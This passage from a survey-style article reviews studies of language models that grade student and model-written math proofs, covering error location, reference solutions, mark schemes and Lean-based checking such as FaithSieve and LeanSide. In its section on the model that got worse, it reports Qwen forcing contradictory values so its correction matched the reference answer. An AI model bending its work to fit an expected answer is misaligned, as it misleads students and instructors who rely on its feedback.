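If the translation passes, the system tries to prove the claim or, if the move looked wrong, to disprove it. It does not count a failed attempt as evidence either way. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, a model decides based on everything collected.

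In one example, a proof established that 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then concluded that a = 4/3. Lean confirmed that a cannot be 4/3, which places the error in that step. The paper's explanation gives the correct value as 4/5, but the two equations yield 8/5. Lean checked only the claim about 4/3, so the error's location is right even though the explanation is wrong.

### How often the blame falls on the wrong step

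The gap between the two accuracies understates the problem for a student whose proof is faulty, because the test set also includes valid proofs. These have no wrong line to find, so each one narrows the gap. The counts for GPT-5.4 separate the valid proofs from the faulty ones.

| Outcome | Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | Olympiad, FaithSieve | Textbook, GPT-5.4 alone | Textbook, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
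| Valid proofs accepted | 120 of 153 | 139 of 153 | 108 of 130 | 121 of 130 |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 189 of 197 | 189 of 197 | 66 of 70 | 64 of 70 |
| Rejected, with the right step named | 133 | 146 | 42 | 48 |
| Rejected, with the wrong step named | 56 | 43 | 24 | 16 |

When GPT-5.4 alone rejected an invalid textbook proof, it identified the wrong step as the error 36% of the time. FaithSieve reduced this to 25%, and reduced the rate on olympiad proofs from 30% to 23%. Most of FaithSieve's gain in exact accuracy came from raising fewer false alarms on valid proofs, which accounted for 19 of its 32 additional correct answers on the olympiad set and 13 of 19 on the textbook set. FaithSieve also located errors more accurately, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

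Splitting the steps seems essential. Without it, the GPT-5.4 version reached only 60.9% exact accuracy on the olympiad set, well below GPT-5.4 alone. But splitting can also change a proof's first error. Two experts audited 50 proofs and found that the split version preserved the original first error in 43. In the other seven, the later stages worked from a proof that no longer had the same first error.

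The faithfulness check also misses some unfaithful translations. Experts judged 20 of 135 sampled translations to be unfaithful, and the check had accepted 13 of those 20. With GPT-5.4, the whole process used about 125,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per proof, 137 times as many as asking the model directly.

### The right verdict for the right reason

The first error in a proof may be minor and a later one fatal, so *AdvancedMathBench*, released in July 2026, records both. Experts annotated 888 proofs that language models had written for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. They marked the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix. They also wrote a comment explaining what was wrong.

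One of these proofs is meant to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two conventions for the direction of a perpendicular vector, a mistake that can be fixed. The fatal error is at step 9. By then the proof has shown only that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, and it never shows that one exists. A test that accepted only the first error would count a comment about the vector as right and a comment about the missing argument as wrong.

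A second model compares the first model's objections with the expert's comment to check whether the first model found the right mathematical problem. An objection counts only if it names the same step and gives essentially the same reason. The second model's assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs after checking step and reason |
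|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 |

The check lowers the 11 models' scores on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points. Even the lower scores are generous, because a model gets half marks for rejecting a proof for largely the wrong reasons. It gets three-quarters if it finds the fatal error but misses some smaller ones. GPT-5.5, which scored 55.1, may therefore have found the main problem in as few as 37% of the invalid proofs.

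Two features of the test lower the scores. It counts a proof with only recoverable errors as incorrect, so a model can lose marks for accepting an argument that is sound apart from a slip. The researchers also favoured proofs that a model had judged inconsistently across repeated checks, which makes the set harder than ordinary homework. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.4 rejected 96% of the invalid olympiad proofs in the FaithSieve test while the newer GPT-5.5 rejected only 73% here.

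When GPT-5.5 accepted an invalid proof, the most common cause was an unjustified logical leap in the proof (51 of 112 cases). When it rejected a valid proof, it was almost always too strict (94 of 95 cases), for example about a routine omission. Both kinds of mistake depend on how much a proof has to spell out, so checking calculations better would not remove them.

### Wrong lines in students' work

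All the proofs in these tests came from language models. The closest evidence from students concerns word problems. *MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) contains 4,048 handwritten solutions from six university students, and 998 of the solutions were incorrect. Three experts in mathematics education marked the wrong equations and explained the errors.

One student had to find the length of two equally long trains from the time one took to pass the other. The student correctly multiplied the difference in speed by the time to get 400 metres, but gave this as the length of each train instead of their combined length. The experts marked that equation as the error although its arithmetic is right, so a model that only checked calculations would miss it.

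The reasoning model o1-mini had an F1 of 94.7% at judging whether a solution was correct. On the incorrect solutions, the equations it named exactly matched the experts' only 42% of the time. Llama 3 70B scored 88.2% and 32.1% on the same two measures. The gap between judging solutions and locating errors looks larger than the one in FaithSieve, but the measures differ. If correct solutions are the positive class for F1, as seems likely, a program that accepted every solution would score about 86%. The models are also several generations old.

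Some of the mistakes were omissions. When a student had stopped before finishing, the experts usually marked no equation as wrong because everything written was right, but o1-mini still picked one. The same can happen with a proof that stops before its conclusion, because a system that must output a line number cannot report that the next line is missing.

Longer solutions may also be harder to diagnose. The student with the highest marks wrote the most equations, about seven per problem. Four versions of Llama 3 8B named that student's errors exactly in only 9% of cases on average, compared with 14% to 36% for the other five students. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the solutions is the reason, though with only six students, something else about that student's work could easily explain the result.

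### What to say when the line is uncertain

When a comment misses the error by one step, how much time the student loses can depend on whether it points to the step before or the step after. In the proof that n² − 1 is even, a comment that blames step 3 points to a false equation. A student who tries n = 3 will see the equation fail and can trace the mistake back to step 2. A comment that blames step 1 sends the student to check a valid step. Exact accuracy counts both comments as equally wrong, and none of these studies reports how often a wrong location fell just after the real error.

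A line number is more useful with an explanation of the error. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a language model retry 877 solutions to competition problems after their system had flagged a fault in each. The model reached the right answer 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when also given a description of each fault and its severity.

Ideally, a system would name a line when it is sure and say less when it isn't. But repeating the question doesn't reliably show how sure it should be. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B 241 times to find the first error in each of 200 answers from BIG-Bench Mistake. For 90 of the answers, it gave the same reply every time, but across all 200, its most common reply was right only 51% of the time. For 54 answers, none of the 241 replies was right. The model is small and had its reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models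 may do better, but consistent replies alone are not enough to justify a confident comment.

A safer rule is to name a line only when the comment can include something the student can check. For step 2, that could be "For n = 3, your formula gives 7, but 3² is 9." When the system can show that an equation fails but not where the mistake is, it can give a range, such as "Your formula for n² − 1 fails for n = 3. Check how you got from step 1 to step 3." A range gives the student more to read but is less likely to exclude the real error.

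A question works well when it is unclear whether a step is wrong at all. If the proof never says that k is an integer, a student who is asked "What kind of number is k?" and knows the answer can add three words. The question also avoids calling the omission a gap when it may not count as one in the course. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise recommend presenting uncertain cases as uncertain, and using feedback in teaching to help students inspect and repair their reasoning. They did not test this advice on students, and some students will read any question about a step as a sign that it is wrong.

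## What a reference solution in the prompt changes

With a reference solution, the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In the proof about four consecutive integers, a reference that derives a factor of 8 from the two even numbers makes it easier to detect that the student's argument guarantees only a factor of 4.

The same reference can lead a model to treat any difference from it as an error. Another student might prove that 24 divides the product of four consecutive positive integers by noting that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) is 24 times the number of ways to choose four objects from n + 3, which is a whole number. The proof is valid, but it never mentions even numbers or multiples of 3, so a model that looks for those steps will report them missing.

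A flawed proof's resemblance to the reference solution can also mislead a model. With a reference solution and a mark scheme in the prompt, GPT-5 Mini gave the flawed cupcake proof most of the marks because the proof used the right theorem in the right place.

### Finding the first error with a reference

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models from 2024 to name the first wrong step in two sets of worked solutions. One set has 1,002 solutions to school word problems, with about six steps each. The other has 2,077 solutions to competition problems, with about 13 steps each. Language models produced both sets, although the paper calls them student solutions.

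Each model looked for the error in three setups. It received the problem and the faulty solution alone, then with the reference solution, and then with a corrected version of the faulty solution instead of the reference. The model had written the corrected version itself beforehand, when it was given the reference and told to change only what was wrong. The table shows how often each model correctly identified the faulty step.

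| Model | School, no reference | School, reference | School, corrected version | Competition, no reference | Competition, reference | Competition, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
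| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Random guess | 18.3% | | | 9.5% | | |

The reference solution helped five of the six models on both sets. But even with it, GPT-4o marked the wrong step as the error in more than a third of the school solutions and more than half of the competition solutions.

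The test has two limitations. The prompt told the models to write only a step number, so they could not first write out a comparison between the student's solution and the reference. Every solution also contained an error, so the test could not show whether models wrongly reject valid solutions that differ from the reference.

### Why a corrected version of the student's work helps

A reference solution is hard to compare with a solution that takes different steps. In one school problem, the faulty solution took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference took three steps and never used x. The faulty solution shared no intermediate result with the reference until its fourth step.

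The same difficulty arises in the proof that n² − 1 is even when n is odd. Suppose the reference argues that n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is even. The student wrote n = 2k + 1 and squared it wrongly, and nothing in the reference corresponds to that line. A corrected version keeps the student's method:

1. Write n = 2k + 1, where k is an integer.
2. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1.
3. So n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
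4. This is a multiple of 2, so n² − 1 is even.

The first line that differs from the student's proof is step 2, where the error is. The model now finds the error mostly while writing the correction.

Corrected versions helped the weaker models most. On school problems, Llama 3 70B gained 12 percentage points over the ordinary reference, while GPT-4o gained one, which could easily be chance. On competition problems, GPT-4o gained six.

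Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a model would find an error. The most informative input was how closely the reference matched the solution before the error. It accounted for 17.9% of the total importance score, compared with 1.1% for whether the model could solve the problem. These scores tend to be higher for inputs that take many values than for yes-or-no inputs, so the difference is probably exaggerated.

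The method may work less well for gaps. A natural correction of the four-integers proof would change step 2 to mention both even numbers, because both are needed for the repair. The first altered line would then be step 2, which is valid, but the student's error is in step 4. The solutions in this test consist mostly of calculations, where a correction usually starts at the line containing the error.

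### The model that got worse

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving mathematics problems, scored 45.0% on the school problems without the reference and 30.4% with it. With its own corrected versions, it scored 19.1%, about the same as guessing. On the competition problems, the reference raised its score, but the corrected version removed the gain.

Annotators checked a sample of 15 corrections from each model and judged about 70% of Qwen's to be right, compared with at least 93% for every other model. In one example, Qwen left the student's error in place and later gave several contradictory values of x, apparently to force the final answer to match the reference. It had solved the same step correctly when working on the problem alone.

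Qwen also solved 87% of the competition problems, more than any other model in the test, but located only 22% of the errors without a reference. To check the link within each model, the researchers used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes:

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Here a is the number of cases where the model solved the problem and found the error, b where it only solved the problem, c where it only found the error, and d where it did neither. The researchers treat values under 0.2 as weak, and the largest of their 36 values was 0.134.

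A weak correlation can still matter in practice. The largest, 0.134, was for Qwen on school problems without a reference solution. Given how often Qwen solved the problems and found the errors, this means it found the error about 18 percentage points more often in problems it could solve than in those it couldn't. The same calculation gives about seven points for GPT-4o on competition problems. Being able to solve a problem therefore seems to help somewhat, but an instructor can't assume that a model that solves it will also find the student's mistake.

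### Whether newer models still need the help

Newer models locate errors more often. In the FaithSieve test, GPT-5.4, used on its own, named the right step in 68% of the invalid olympiad proofs and 60% of the invalid textbook proofs. GPT-4o scored 39% on competition problems without a reference, though it was tested on a different set of solutions. Reasoning models can also compare two arguments at length before they answer, even if the prompt asks only for a step number.

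Stronger models could benefit either more or less from a reference. A model that finds most errors unaided has less to gain from one, but it may also be better at using it. The evidence from 2025 reasoning models doesn't settle this because it concerns marks rather than error location. Settling it would require repeating the three-way comparison with current models and including valid alternative solutions in the test set.

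### Marks with references and mark schemes

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* compares four prompts on 435 model-written proofs of competition problems. Each of six models marked the proofs from 0 to 7 with a reference solution, a mark scheme, both or neither. The table gives the average difference from the experts' marks, with the bias in brackets. A positive bias means the model was too generous.

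| Model | Neither | Reference only | Mark scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
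| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

A reference solution alone reduced every model's error by 0.1 to 0.6 points, while a mark scheme alone reduced it by 0.6 to 1.5 points. This makes sense for partial marks, because a reference solution shows a complete proof but not how many marks an incomplete one should get.

Adding the reference solution to the mark scheme raised the marks all six models gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Only o3 became more accurate, and its improvement was within the margin of error. If the models had mainly used the reference to penalise proofs that differed from it, their marks should have fallen.

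Some of the advantage of the mark schemes comes from the design of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the official solutions, and the experts marked with the same schemes. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. This was still lower than its error of 1.33 with the reference alone.

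The reference and mark scheme together made o3 stricter with weak proofs and less strict with strong ones. Without them, o3 marked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too high. Adding them raised its marks for proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points by about 0.8 points. These averages do not separate proofs that follow the official solution from proofs that take another route, so the strong proofs may mostly have resembled the reference.

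One proof used an inequality that fails when certain numbers exceed 1. When o3 had the reference solution and mark scheme, it identified the failure and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Among the 20 proofs whose marks with and without this material differed most, 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

The extra material seemed to help most on problems that o3 could not solve itself. Without it, o3's marks were 1.4 points too high on problems where its own proofs scored 2 or less. This appears to conflict with the weak link that Srivatsa and colleagues found between solving problems and locating errors, but the comparison doesn't show that failing to solve a problem caused the high marks. Hard problems also produce more bad proofs, and o3 marked bad proofs too high in general.

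### Matching the reference to the proof

When a problem can be solved in several ways, the model could receive the reference solution closest to the student's proof. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) built a marking system that does this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in *RefGrader*. It groups correct solutions from an online forum by similarity of ideas and chooses the group most like the student's proof. It then breaks a solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps, divides seven points among them and marks the proof.

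The researchers tested it on 90 proofs of olympiad problems that Gemini itself wrote, and on proofs by 12 models for two 2025 competitions. The table gives the average difference from human marks, on a scale of 0 to 7.

| What the marker used | Gemini's proofs | Proofs by 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| The proof alone | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Closest reference | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Closest reference and a mark scheme made from it | 1.26 | 1.49 |
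| The same, with more points for ideas that are harder to think of | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| The same, with points for intermediate results reached | 1.20 | 1.26 |

The closest reference solution made little difference unless the model first turned it into a mark scheme. A marker who gave every proof the average mark would have been off by about 1.68 points on Gemini's proofs and 1.87 on the other proofs. Gemini did worse than that on both sets without a reference, and still did worse on the second set with the closest reference.

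Despite its poor result, the model could usually tell complete proofs from incomplete ones even without a reference. When awarding partial marks, however, it gave too much credit to proofs that had made little progress. Mark schemes therefore mainly help it judge progress, and an instructor who wants comments on individual steps may see less improvement.

Mahdavi and colleagues did not compare using the closest reference solution with using a single fixed one, so their results don't show how much the matching contributes.

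The marker also counts a contradiction with the reference as proof of an error. This is sound if the reference is right and both texts use their terms in the same way. But suppose the reference uses 2k − 1 for an odd number n and the student uses 2k + 1. Then n² is 4k² − 4k + 1 in the reference and 4k² + 4k + 1 in the student's proof. These look contradictory, but both are correct because k stands for a different number in each.

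The automatic marker in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* similarly gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and specific marking guidelines. Even with the reference, the model sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs.

### When the expected answer is wrong

These tests all used official or other trusted solutions. In the stress tests by Gohr and colleagues, a model wrote its own mark scheme instead.

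For the question about multiples of 6 that are the sum of two primes, the researchers hoped the models' approach would differ from the student's. They expected the models to think of Dirichlet's theorem, which gives infinitely many primes with remainder 1 and infinitely many with remainder 5 on division by 6. The sum of one prime of each kind is always a multiple of 6. The student's elementary proof needs infinitely many primes of only one kind.

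GPT-4.1 wrongly faulted two valid proofs because it wrote nearly identical mark schemes for them around the same unworkable idea, adding 3 to primes that leave a remainder of 3. It rejected the elementary proof. For the proof that used Dirichlet's theorem, it denied that the sums are always multiples of 6, although its own comment included the remainders 5 and 1, which prove that they are.

By contrast, o4-mini expected Dirichlet's theorem but praised the student for avoiding it. Its expected method was heavier than necessary but correct, which may have helped it recognise the student's argument as another proof of the same result. With one exercise and two quite different models, it is impossible to tell whether the sounder scheme or the model's stronger reasoning made the difference.

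In the RSA question, the expected answer itself was wrong. The private key d satisfies

ed = 1 + kφ(N),

where N and e are public, e is 65,537, and k is an unknown whole number smaller than e. The secret quantity φ(N) is N − p − q + 1, where p and q are the two prime factors of N. Because p + q has only about half as many digits as N, replacing φ(N) with N hardly changes the first half of d. Each possible k then gives one of the roughly 65,000 candidates that the eavesdropper can hash.

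All three models predicted that the hash would protect the key, and all three accepted the reasoning in a student's answer that made the same claim. GPT-5 called the conclusion correct and added that the hash reveals nothing because about 2⁷⁴⁴ strings of 1,000 bits share any given 256-bit hash. The count is right but irrelevant, because the public key already rules out nearly all those strings. GPT-5 also corrected a minor slip about factoring N, which would make its comment look more trustworthy to a student.

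o4-mini was not even consistent. It told the student with the wrong answer that the eavesdropper could learn at most 256 digits' worth of information. It told the student with the largely correct answer that the eavesdropper learns none.

If an instructor prepares one mark scheme for everybody, students will not get conflicting standards of this kind, but a mistake in that scheme can affect the whole class.

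### Correct references that still mislead

A correct reference can cause errors if the model takes its wording too literally. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch studied a mock statistics exam held at the University of Munich in January 2024 (*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, 2025). A platform sent GPT-4 each task with the instructor's answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments across 70 students and 38 tasks, and 167 of them (7%) contained an error. The tasks were short calculations and interpretations, not proofs.

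One question asked students to interpret a coefficient of 0.3021 relating household income to holiday spending. Ten students correctly replied that each extra euro of income goes with 0.3021 euros more spending. GPT-4 told them this was wrong and the figure was 30 cents, probably because the instructor's answer had "30 cents".

In another task, students calculated chi-squared, a measure of association between two variables. They could calculate it from the frequencies expected by chance or use a shortcut formula, as the instructor's answer did. In 14 comments, GPT-4 displayed the shortcut formula but explained the longer method using expected frequencies.

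These two problems account for 24 of the 167 faulty comments. GPT-4's most common errors were using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one (34 comments) and mistaking a variable that recorded whether a household had children for the number of children (30 comments). GPT-4 also sometimes ignored the intermediate values that the exam supplied for students who could not do an earlier part, and treated answers based on them as wrong.

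Errors were more common in comments on incorrect answers (11%) than in comments on correct ones (3%). Two tasks accounted for 38% of the errors, so testing a few sample answers for each task would probably have revealed many of them. Herklotz and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instructor's answers, so their study doesn't show how many errors those answers prevented.

A warning may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. At Princeton, o3-mini sometimes took marks off for using a different approach even though its prompt allowed it.

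### Why fuller solutions made no difference in logic

In the propositional logic study by Yasir and colleagues, adding the rule and supporting statements to the expected next step made almost no difference overall. Every prompt already contained the expected step, so the study compared a fuller reference with a shorter one, whereas the gains reported elsewhere came from comparing a reference with none.

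The extra information also helped little in the hardest cases. If the expected step is A and the student validly infers B instead, the model has to check whether B follows from the statements the student already has, and knowing which rule produces A does not help with that. A full reference for a long proof can help more, because it may contain facts that the student's argument also needs.

The measured effect of a reference solution also depends on the test material. In the first-error test, every solution contained an error, so treating differences from the reference as errors did limited harm. Many of the competition proofs were weak, and marking those more strictly was often an improvement. The logic study included many valid alternative proofs, which made the harm detectable. A course where most students are right but use different methods may be closer to the logic study in this respect,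 even though its proofs look more like the competition ones.

### Choosing and using a reference

An instructor's solution is usually correct and shows how much detail the course expects. But official solutions occasionally contain mistakes, as o4-mini found at Imperial, and they normally present only one method. An instructor can reduce the second problem by listing the results the proof must establish and leaving the method open.

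Solutions written by models are cheaper but can share the marker's misconceptions. Gohr and colleagues suggest having a person review them, generating several versions, and looking into major disagreements. Comparing versions would not have helped with the RSA question, where three different models agreed on the wrong answer.

Their main test gives some support for preparing a mark scheme, even if no one reviews it. The median of the eight models' lowest correlations with human marks was 0.46 when the model first wrote a scheme for the exercise, and 0.38 when it commented directly. But another prompt that used a mark scheme reached only 0.34, so the details of the prompt matter too.

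Mark schemes written by models also tend to follow the official solution. Experts who reviewed such schemes for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* rated 35 of 36 as mostly correct or better, but complained that many gave marks for merely stating a lemma. For one olympiad problem, the human scheme gave marks for the strength of the bound a student proved, while the model's scheme gave marks for the steps of the official proof. A student who proved a useful bound in another way could lose marks under the model's scheme.

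Several reference solutions can cover more approaches, provided the model does not combine them. The prompt that generated these marking schemes required a separate list of points for each approach, and the marker had to use only the list with the highest total. Otherwise, a student could add up points from two unfinished proofs.

A corrected version of the student's own proof works as a reference even when the student takes an approach that nobody foresaw, but it requires another model call for every submission. It also fails badly if the model leaves the error in, as Qwen did. Checking that the corrected version is valid before using it would catch some of these failures.

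Telling a model to accept other methods works better for some models than others. The competition test compared a flexible instruction, which let models credit equivalent steps, with a strict one, which told them to penalise departures from the marking scheme. o3 had a lower average error with the flexible instruction (0.96 compared with 1.10). Gemini (1.23 compared with 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 compared with 1.37) did better with the strict one, because both had been too generous.

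However, the strict version made all three models worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Models that marked too high came closer to the experts' marks only because the strict version lowered the three models' marks by about 0.3 points on average. The flexible instruction therefore seems safer for feedback to students, even with a model that marks too high.

Another option is for the model to check first whether each step follows from the student's earlier steps and the results the course allows, and only then compare the proof with the reference to look for missing parts. GPT-5 did poorly in Imperial's main test, but it did very well on four of five difficult cases when it analysed the answer before writing feedback. This hints that delaying the comparison could work, but nobody has compared the two orders directly.

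Instructors can test their own prompt with a few proofs they already know to be valid or invalid. For the four-integers exercise, these could include the counting proof, which is valid but looks nothing like the reference, and a proof that follows the reference closely but falsely claims that the product of any two even numbers is a multiple of 8. A system that rejects the first or accepts the second is judging proofs by how closely they resemble the reference.

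## Checking feedback with formal proof tools and step-by-step verification

A system that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones doesn't need a reference solution. It can use Lean to check the steps, or have a language model examine each one separately under strict rules. Both approaches can catch errors that a single reading misses, but they can also reject valid work, for different reasons.

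### The divisibility proof in LeanSide

LeanSide, which Guo and colleagues presented in October 2026, serves an advanced undergraduate course in linear algebra. Language models do all the work except the final check, which Lean does. The proof that 24 divides the product of any four consecutive integers lies outside that course, but it would pass through the system roughly like this:

1. A model works out what unclear words refer to. In step 2, "them" means the four integers.
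2. The model splits the text into the smallest claims that stand on their own. For each claim, it identifies the starting point, the conclusion and the reason. Step 2 would probably become three claims: one integer is even, one is a multiple of 3, and 6 divides the product.
3. Another model writes each claim as a Lean statement, with a placeholder where the proof should go.
4. A third model tries to prove each statement. If Lean rejects the attempt, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
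5. If every claim passes, the system tries to combine the claims into a proof of the whole exercise.
6. A model turns the Lean statements and any error messages back into ordinary language for the student.

Guo and colleagues chose fast models for the proving to keep the wait short. These are weaker at proving, so the researchers gave them a library of small results. Some of the results correspond to items in the mark scheme, and others are facts that students need not write down. They had stronger models draft the Lean proofs, ran the system on old exam answers that had earned full marks, and added results wherever it failed. People still have to sort the results into the two kinds for each exercise.

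### A true conclusion with a bad reason

Whether LeanSide would catch the error in step 4 depends on how it words the Lean statement. One possible version concerns any integer P:

```
lemma step4 (P : ℤ) (h4 : 4 ∣ P) (h6 : 6 ∣ P) : 24 ∣ P
```

The brackets hold the assumptions, and the claim follows the last colon. This statement is false, because P could be 12. Another version keeps the product from the exercise:

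```
lemma step4 (n : ℤ)
  (h4 : 4 ∣ n*(n+1)*(n+2)*(n+3))
  (h6 : 6 ∣ n*(n+1)*(n+2)*(n+3)) :
  24 ∣ n*(n+1)*(n+2)*(n+3)
```

This statement is true, since 24 always divides that product. A prover could ignore the student's reasoning, show that 8 divides the product, take the factor of 3 from the assumption about 6, and conclude that 24 divides it. Lean would accept the proof, and the student would see a green mark beside the faulty step.

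LeanSide includes the exercise's assumptions in every statement, so it would probably produce something like the longer version. Its warning about large jumps might not help, because the prover might need only one result from the mark scheme, the fact about 8.

Stating every step as generally as possible would not solve the problem. Step 1, that one of the four integers is divisible by 4, is true only because the integers are consecutive. A translation that dropped this fact would turn a valid step into a false one. The system has to work out which facts the student relied on, and students often don't write them down.

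Similarly, one step in the course passed only because both sides of an equation reduced to 0, which was not the student's reason. Another passed because the prover used the exercise's final conclusion to prove it, although LeanSide attached a large-jump warning to that step.

### Results on 137 student proofs

Guo and colleagues collected 137 proofs from study sessions with 23 students. Two researchers who knew the course judged the proofs, and the instructor settled disagreements. Of these proofs, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but stopped too early.

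LeanSide marked 11 of the students' 56 correct proofs (20%) as containing an error and another 4 (7%) as incomplete, so it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of them.

The step counts show where the errors arise. They leave out four steps that were too ambiguous to judge.

| Steps | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated faithfully | 1,020 | 95 |
| Translated faithfully and flagged | 40 | 94 |
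| Translated faithfully and accepted | 980 | 1 |

On faithfully translated steps, LeanSide had a false alarm rate of 4% and missed one of the 95 errors, a wrong claim that it misclassified as a repetition of a known fact. Because correct steps were much more common than incorrect ones, even a 4% rate produced many false flags. By the paper's counts, 40 of the 134 flags on these steps were false, or about 30%, though the paper does not calculate this percentage.

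The experts judged steps against each question's mark scheme, so they could count a mathematically valid step as wrong if its level of detail didn't fit the scheme. Some of the 94 "correct" flags may therefore be about detail rather than logic.

Many of the false rejections came from gaps in the library. When a student used an unusual strategy, or stated a true fact that no expected solution needed, the prover could lack the results needed to check the step. Other false rejections came from details that mathematicians leave unstated. If a student wrote P = UΣV without giving the sizes of the matrices, LeanSide could treat them as ordinary numbers.

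### What Lean's guarantee covers

Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its formal assumptions. It has no access to the student's sentence, so it cannot detect whether the formal statement means the same thing.

LeanSide translated 22 of the 117 wrong steps unfaithfully (19%), compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones (2%). Wrong steps are harder to translate because a mistake can make the Lean statement meaningless. If a student forgets to transpose a matrix, for example, the two matrices may no longer have compatible sizes. Lean rejects the statement before any proof attempt, and the translating model puts the transpose back. This kind of repair accounted for 12 unfaithful translations, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve the student's mistakes.

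If the translation repairs a student's wrong step, the prover can prove the repaired statement, and the student's error gets a green mark. LeanSide caught between 80% and 99% of the wrong steps overall. The lower figure assumes it accepted all 22 wrong steps that were translated unfaithfully, and the higher figure assumes it flagged them all. To guard against such repairs, LeanSide shows students its interpretation of each step, and they must confirm every one before they submit the assignment.

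A rejection can be misleading too, because failing to find a proof does not show that a statement is false. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how often provers fail on steps that have a proof. It turns textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 separate Lean statements. Each statement comes with a proof that Lean has accepted, so when a prover fails, it has missed a proof that exists.

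Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the best of three small models built for writing Lean proofs, proved 35% of the statements with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 88% of a sample of 280 statements. If a feedback tool treated every failure to find a proof as a student error, it would wrongly flag about one valid step in eight even with these two models. An average exercise in the set has about nine such steps. If failures were independent, only about 31% of valid nine-step proofs would pass unflagged.

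A course tool could do better, because analysis is harder for provers than most first-year material and Xie and colleagues capped the length of each attempt. Still, proving steps separately is far easier than proving whole exercises. GPT-5.6-sol proved only 21% of the complete exercises that the 280 statements came from, and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 14%.

Trying to disprove a statement as well as prove it gives a third possible result, which FaithSieve uses and LeanSide does not.

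| Result | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The translation may have repaired a mistake, or the proof may use a different reason |
| Lean accepts a disproof | The formal statement is false | The translation may have altered a valid step |
| Neither | Nothing | The step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the search may have been too weak |

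A comment that calls a step wrong is justified only if the search has disproved the step and the translation is faithful. When the search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the system should report that it could not confirm the step. Running the search again may change the outcome. One student using LeanSide submitted the same unfinished proof twice. The first run produced a baffling message about conjugate transposes, which the course didn't use, and the second produced a helpful hint.

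Lean's error messages are also a poor basis for explanations. Only 61 of LeanSide's 97 messages about failed steps explained the fault. When every step had passed but the proof was unfinished, 3 of 13 error messages were understandable, compared with 11 of 13 hints about what to do next. The hints came from the library, whose results people had matched to the mark scheme, so students recognised their level of detail.

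### LeanTutor, the earlier design

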